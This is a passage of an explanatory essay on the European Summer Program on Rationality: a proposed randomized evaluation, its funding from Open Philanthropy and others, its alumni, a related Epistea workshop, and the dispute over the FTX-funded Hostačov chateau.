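He considered a compromise in which the staff would rank 40 applicants, admit the best 20 and draw lots among the rest for ten more places. But each group would gain only ten people a year, and after four years the trial still could not detect an effect smaller than 0.73. It also could not measure the camp's effect on the strongest students. He wanted instead to attract many more of them, about 90 excellent applicants a year, of whom 30 would attend. He thought this would take roughly four times as much advertising.

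Reapplication was another difficulty, because a control student who came to the camp a year later would no longer be a control. ESPR would therefore have to turn away some of its best applicants twice. Sempere suggested choosing both groups first and then tossing a coin, so that the rejected students would know they had only been unlucky. His other draft mentioned a kinder method from J-PAL, admitting people at random for either this year or the next. At ESPR, though, some 19-year-olds would be too old by the next year, and the comparison would end after a year, long before most career decisions.

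Control students could also go to SPARC instead. Sempere wanted to prevent this but expected that doing so would be contentious. If one in ten went and benefited as much as ESPR students, the measured effect of ESPR would shrink by a tenth. He also expected some control students to read Daniel Kahneman, Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky at home. He listed this as a problem, but a funder should want to know how ESPR students compare with interested teenagers who have only the books, because the camp costs $5,000 more than a reading list.

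Sempere was interested in cheaper versions of the camp for the same reason. The organizers could record the classes, send them to bright students and answer their questions. Some CFAR instructors strongly believed that teaching in person works much better. He wanted to test this, and suggested using the students on the cheaper course as a second control group.

Rejected applicants would have no obligation to answer the surveys. Sempere first thought of giving money to a malaria charity for each completed survey, then realized that this would appeal most to the altruistic students and distort the results. He settled on paying people $10 to $15 per survey, and estimated the total at $2,400 to $14,400. The upper figure assumes 60 people a year, but his larger design has 90, which would raise it to $21,600. Even that is under 4% of what the camps would cost, and he rightly saw volunteers' time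 as a larger commitment than the money. A couple of students each year would also fail to get visas in time.

Sempere also worried about doing harm. He thought a weak or interrupted trial could start a public quarrel, and a negative result would be terrible if CFAR then rejected his method of measurement. He also thought he might be wrong about the existing evidence and cost CFAR money it badly needed. Even so, he wrote that on the evidence available he would feel "uncomfortable" saying that ESPR should expand.

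### Trials and proposals since 2018

No published trial of ESPR has turned up. Aparicio Fenoll, Coda Moscarola and Zaccagni (2021) report a randomized trial of a mathematics camp for gifted high school students, so it is possible to randomize places at such a camp. Their trial studied short-run effects, however, while the hopes for ESPR were about careers.

The same argument came up again on the EA Forum in 2026, about programs that prepare people for jobs in AI safety. An evaluation specialist audited 17 of them, not including ESPR, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two gave the response rate for the surveys behind their claims. The programs with the most money tended to disclose the least, as one would expect if Sempere was right about incentives. A staff member at MATS, one of the largest programs, replied that Coefficient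 Giving had investigated the program's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. If so, the funder does want good evidence, but outsiders can't check it.

The auditor proposed comparing people who barely got in with people who barely missed admission. Selection is never exact, so the two groups should be similar. Programs could look up what both groups went on to do, without turning away anyone they would otherwise have admitted.

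This would suit ESPR better than Sempere's trial in some ways. The students of 2016 are now in their late twenties, so many have already made the choices that the funder hoped to influence. Comparing the students from ten camps of 30 with an equal number of applicants who narrowly missed admission would give a minimum detectable effect of about 0.26. That figure is optimistic, because only applicants near the cutoff can be compared fairly. The organizers would also need to have kept their old rankings, and would probably need permission to use them.

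Several commenters objected that a few outstanding people may account for most of a program's impact, and that these people are rarely near the cutoff. The auditor answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points seem right, and only random admission among the strongest applicants would show how much the program adds for them. One commenter recommended trying this for a single round. Others found it unfair, or thought AI was advancing too fast to risk admitting a weaker group. ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, published its own impact assessment in response to the audit and said it would aim to follow up with rejected applicants from its next cohort.

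## Growth, funding and public accounts, 2019 to 2026

Sempere's trial seems to have produced no results, but the camp's funding grew. In 2019, when ESPR had just become independent of CFAR, Open Philanthropy gave it $510,000 over two years, 50% more per year than under the 2017 grant. In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave another $4,715,000, almost five times its earlier grants for the camp combined.

The 2022 grant was for general support of ESPR's summer programs and for an alumni residency in London. Sempere had estimated that a camp cost more than $150,000. At $150,000 each, the grant would have paid for about 31 camps. It probably paid for fewer, since a residency in London is expensive, but Open Philanthropy did not publish a budget or an end date. No account of how the residency went has turned up.

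### Larger grants, shorter explanations

Open Philanthropy gave a paragraph of reasoning for its $340,000 grant in 2017 and a single sentence for its $4.7 million grant. That sentence placed the grant within its work on "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", the same reason it gave in 2019. Neither the 2019 write-up nor the one for the $4.7 million grant includes results from earlier camps, although ESPR's staff reviewed the 2019 text before publication.

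The foundation was slightly more open about the American camp, SPARC, for which it gave CFAR $700,000 in August 2022. Longterm Wiki's *Center for Applied Rationality* reproduces its explanation that SPARC could encourage students to pursue ideas and projects related to effective altruism and catastrophic risks. Given what it had written in 2017, the foundation probably hoped for the same from ESPR. SPARC had been running for ten years by then, but the explanation was still about what the camp might do in the future.

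Open Philanthropy made at least two more grants under FABRIC's name, so presumably in 2023 or later. It announced $500,000 over two years for free camps in *FABRIC rationality camp programs* and $1,436,000 over two years in *FABRIC general support*. Its explanations for both are as short as those for the earlier grants. Together with the 2019 and 2022 grants, the foundation's direct support totals about $7.2 million.

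Other funders have since contributed. ESPR tells applicants that a grant from Carina Initiatives keeps the programs free. According to Zeffy's directory entry *Fiscal Sponsorship*, Carina looks for projects that identify and develop mathematical talent. Impala's *Carina Initiatives Inc* puts Carina's 2024 giving at $9.1 million across 31 grantees, an average of about $290,000 each. The size of FABRIC's share does not seem to be public. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a further $10,000 from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, plus a matching pledge of $75,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to FABRIC*.

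Carina's involvement is relevant to the argument over recruitment in 2017 because a funder that wants to develop mathematicians has no obvious reason to care whether they become effective altruists. Its money should therefore put less pressure on the staff to recruit. However, no published standard from Carina for judging the camp has turned up.

### More camps of the same size

ESPR still takes about 30 students at a time, so the organizers grew by running more camps. ESPR's sister programs at FABRIC include the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR), for ages 16 to 21, and the Asian Spring Programme on Rationality (ASPR). FABRIC and SPARC also jointly run the Wandering Applied Rationality Program (WARP), which alternates between Europe and the US.

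FABRIC lists four camps for 2024: ESPR and WARP in Oxford, PAIR in Somerset and ASPR in Taiwan. It lists three for 2025 and only ESPR and PAIR for 2026. The expansion may have partly reversed, but WARP's alternation would account for one missing camp in 2025, and the list may be incomplete.

### The survey behind the 2021 call

Between the two big grants to ESPR, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for more programs of this kind. The call includes what seems to be the only evidence the foundation has publicly offered on ESPR's later effects. The foundation had surveyed about 200 people whom its advisors considered promising for work on improving the long-term future, most of whom had recently changed careers in a way it liked. Several said SPARC and ESPR had been helpful and that they would recommend the camps to people like themselves.

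The answers are some evidence of the camps' value, because the respondents had already done the sort of thing the foundation hoped students would do, and some of them mentioned the camps when asked an open question about how to interest similar people. But the foundation chose the respondents because of how they had turned out, so their answers can't show what usually happens to a camper.

The call also gives no separate number for ESPR. The four camps from 2016 to 2019 had about 110 students and used roughly $715,000 of the foundation's money. If five respondents had meant ESPR rather than SPARC, that would be one success for every 22 students, at about $143,000 per success. A funder might well be happy with that if the camp caused those successes, but here too nobody asked what respondents would have done without it.

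The case for reaching people young had more data to support it. Respondents had first come across EA or related ideas at 20 on average, and about a quarter had done so by 18. On average, they thought 16 would have been the best age to do so. But the respondents were people who liked the ideas, and someone who came across the ideas at 16 and found them off-putting would not have been in the sample.

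EA groups did much better in the same survey. Respondents named them more often than anything else when listing what had most increased their expected impact, and most of those mentions were of university groups. Far more people go through university groups than camps, so this does not show that camps are worse value, but anyone using the survey to justify a camp should also consider the results for university groups.

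The foundation mentioned that some other high school projects had reported less success, but thought they provided little evidence about programs like ESPR because they were less targeted. That seems fair, but if ESPR's students do well because they were carefully selected, the camp itself deserves less of the credit.

Two other parts of the call are relevant to the dispute over recruitment. Open Philanthropy warned that programs for young people could do harm by giving them negative experiences, and it wanted staff who respected students' "intellectual autonomy". One of its hypothetical examples was a summer school structured like SPARC and ESPR but "with a more explicitly longtermist focus", meaning more attention to the long-term future. So the foundation evidently didn't see ESPR as a full course in its own priorities, which supports Shen's account of what the camp taught.

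### How the camp described itself

The organizers' descriptions for applicants changed less than the funding. An abstract of the camp's website from ESPR (2021) already has most of today's course list and the promise of concepts and techniques useful "in all walks of life", or nearly those words. The main change was to the item about AI.

The term in the 2017 call was "artificial intelligence". By 2021 it was "AI safety", which ESPR also used in a LessWrong post advertising two runs of the camp in Oxford, probably in 2022. FABRIC wrote just "AI" in its 2024 post and again for 2026. But ESPR's 2026 home page has "AI evaluation", which usually means testing what AI systems can do and whether they are dangerous, and is often part of safety work.

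ESPR may need to cover less about AI now that FABRIC has a separate camp on it. This could explain the reduced emphasis on safety without assuming that the organizers played it down because the collapse of FTX made effective altruism look bad, or because Carina preferred mathematics. The two descriptions from 2026 also differ, which suggests that nobody chose the wording very carefully.

The staff's interests are probably a better guide than the course list to what students hear about. At least five of the 11 leaders and instructors ESPR lists have worked on AI. They include Kulveit, the executive director, who leads a research group on AI alignment, and Neel Nanda, who runs a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models. A student is quite likely to talk about AI safety at dinner, even if it isn't labelled that way in the course list.

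There is mixed evidence on whether the camp was more open about its connections than in 2017. The 2021 website named Open Philanthropy as the source of the free places but did not mention, at least in the abstract, what the foundation hoped for in return. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 226* advertised a program in Oxford for the same ages and attributed it to "the rationalist/EA community". ESPR's own LessWrong post did not mention effective altruism.

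The organizers are most candid about how they think the camp works in the 2026 post. FABRIC listed themes that students commonly appreciate, such as "What's stopping you?" and "Other minds are interesting", and wrote that "a lot of the juice" comes from being around peers and older people who are excited to figure out how the world works. This is closer to the theory Shen argued against, that the company matters more than the classes. If FABRIC is right, Sempere's recorded lectures would have been a poor substitute for the camp.

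### Almost 400 alumni

ESPR's FAQ says that its alumni community has almost 400 people from all over the world. This figure includes alumni of both FABRIC and ESPR. Nine ESPR camps of 30 people would account for only 270, so many of the alumni probably attended a sister camp.

The number shows how many young people the organizers have reached, which is a real achievement for a small nonprofit, but it doesn't measure whether the camps helped them. According to the FAQ, alumni compose music, found startups, research AI, and write science fiction and new theorems. The FAQ gives no counts, and talented teenagers do these things without going to camp. The vast majority of alumni are still at university or younger, according to the FAQ, so it is too early to say much about their careers.

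An older version of the website, quoted on the EA Forum, listed International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalists, web entrepreneurs and student researchers among past participants. Olympiad contestants compete before university, so many of those medals may have come before the camp. The claim is most useful for answering the first of Open Philanthropy's three questions from 2016, whether the camp attracted a good group, and it suggests that the camp did so in at least some years.

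### What a retrospective could look like

People close to ESPR did publish a proper retrospective on another event, a six-day workshop that Epistea ran in Prague in 2019. The workshop was for people with experience of applied rationality, mostly alumni of CFAR and members of a Moscow rationality group. Epistea wanted to teach group rationality, or how people can think and act well together. It borrowed from a Czech tradition of experiential education, in which people learn more from games and shared experiences than from lectures.

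In one game, teams solved problems while one or two members secretly sabotaged the work. In another, players used up a shared resource. When Epistea surveyed participants at the end, half rated two of the coordination games "extremely useful" for improving coordination. Everyone said they would now feel comfortable asking more people for help with a rationality-related task. The average increase was about eight people, though Epistea called this figure imprecise.

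The organizers also admitted that they had scheduled the workshop right next to an AI summer school, which created a "logistical nightmare". They had overestimated people's stamina, and had prepared some activities at the last minute when they should have been running the event or resting. They acknowledged that the sample was small and promised a follow-up survey, whose results don't seem to be public. One participant later commented on Epistea's LessWrong version that they had found a co-founder at the workshop, as well as a close friend and collaborator whom they would probably never have met otherwise.

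None of this proves that the workshop worked, because it had no control group and people tend to give generous feedback on the last day. Still, a reader of the post learns what the organizers tried, what participants thought of it and what went wrong. The post can't have taken more than a few days to write, and ESPR could have published one like it every autumn.

Epistea did not say which activities ESPR had reused, or how anyone had judged their success there. Those details would be worth knowing because ESPR is a camp for teenagers. Epistea had limited the workshop to experienced people, partly because it worried about destabilizing participants prone to mental health problems, and had warned everyone that the content was experimental. Testing activities on adults first is sensible, and a game about shared resources poses little risk, but the introspection exercises would have needed more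 care with teenagers.

The Epistea and ESPR teams probably overlapped. Epistea did not name its organizers, but it wrote that several of them had run similar events, some for talented high school students. Its theory of the mind also drew on a post by "Jan", evidently Kulveit, who was becoming ESPR's director that year. ESPR's organizers were therefore probably familiar with this kind of write-up and may have helped produce one.

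### The chateau

The longest public statement by anyone in charge of ESPR concerns an events venue in Hostačov, a village southeast of Prague. In July 2022 the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange, agreed to give the ESPR association 107 million Czech crowns (about $4.5 million) for the venue. This was separate from the $4.7 million that Open Philanthropy gave that year. CryptoPotato's *Effective Altruism FTX-Linked Charity Org Spent $3.5 Million on Czech Castle* reports, citing a Forbes investigation, that about $3.5 million went on the purchase, mostly to buy the company that owned the chateau.

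The purchase appeared in the Czech property registry in mid-October. FTX went bankrupt nearly four weeks later, and it emerged that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, may have used customers' money fraudulently.

In December a member of the EA Forum read about the chateau in the Czech press and demanded in a post that ESPR give it back. The critic argued that Bankman-Fried had admitted in an interview to mixing funds in violation of FTX's terms, and that the movement should not profit from that. The critic had found no mention of the chateau on the websites of ESPR or the Czech effective altruists, and wanted organizations to disclose purchases of this size. The forum was already arguing about a manor near Oxford that another EA charity had bought.

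Kulveit, the chairman of the ESPR association, posted a long defense of the project in a private capacity. He said he was a friend of Irena Kotíková, who led the project and had applied for the grant. He wrote that the association had sponsored the project because it fitted ESPR's mission of improving how people think, and because the association already had the legal status needed to receive tax-exempt money from a US foundation. He said the association did not own or run the chateau, and that Kotíková had begun planning the venue years before FTX's charity existed. He argued that grant recipients had acted in good faith and had nothing to apologize for, and that a Czech nonprofit would probably break the law by sending a restricted donation to a private company in the Bahamas.

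Kulveit also asked people to be careful about what they posted. He and Kotíková had helped with the Czech government's response to Covid, and opponents of vaccines and lockdowns were using the purchase to attack them. The critic had posted the organizations' listed addresses to show that none was a castle, and removed them when Kotíková asked.

Kotíková then replied herself, writing that there was no legal way at the time to send money "back to FTX" so that it would reliably reach the customers, and that she would wait for the bankruptcy proceedings. She said the chateau belonged to a separate organization, of which she was chief executive. She had always planned to announce the transaction, she said, but it had only gone through that week. She added that the chateau was not an EA project and that she would reconsider it if it did not prove valuable enough.

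The defense of the grantees' good faith did not answer the critic's demand to return the money, since the critic had not accused anyone of a crime and had pointed this out. But Kotíková's practical point was strong in December 2022, because giving the money to the wrong party would have helped no customers and could have left the association liable for it a second time. She had also told the Czech press that she was ready to return it if called upon.

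The critic had a better case on disclosure. Kulveit said it would have been odd to announce the purchase before it was complete, which is true, but by his account it was visible in the registry in October, two months before the post. Kotíková said the purchase had only gone through that week, which doesn't quite match his account, though she may have meant a later step. Two months is not a scandalous delay for a venue that was still preparing to open, but it would have looked better if forum members had heard about the purchase from ESPR first.

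The blog Balloon Juice quoted a 2023 Forbes follow-up that counted the grant among dozens of donations that the bankruptcy proceedings might cover. Kotíková told Forbes that nobody had yet established the exact source of the money or whether the proceedings covered it. The entity that signed the agreement was not among the bankrupt companies, according to CryptoPotato.

Some other recipients were eventually able to return FTX money. BERI, a US nonprofit that supports work on existential risk, returned all of its FTX money through a settlement. Effective Ventures, the charity behind the manor, repaid over $26 million during the bankruptcy and later sold the manor at a loss of £10.7 million, according to Protos' *FTX-linked Effective Ventures sells UK manor at $14.5M loss*. There appears to be no public record of whether ESPR or the chateau's owners reached a similar settlement.

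A Sotheby's agency was offering the chateau for sale at a negotiable price in November 2024, according to Expats.cz's *Historical building for sale, 1800m2, 124673m2 of land*. Czech effective altruists planned a weekend retreat there a year later. Hostačov's *Programming from July through early September 2026* advertised residencies, retreats and weddings for "the first full summer of Hostačov's next chapter", which could mean a new owner or just a new program. ESPR held its camp in Somerset that summer.
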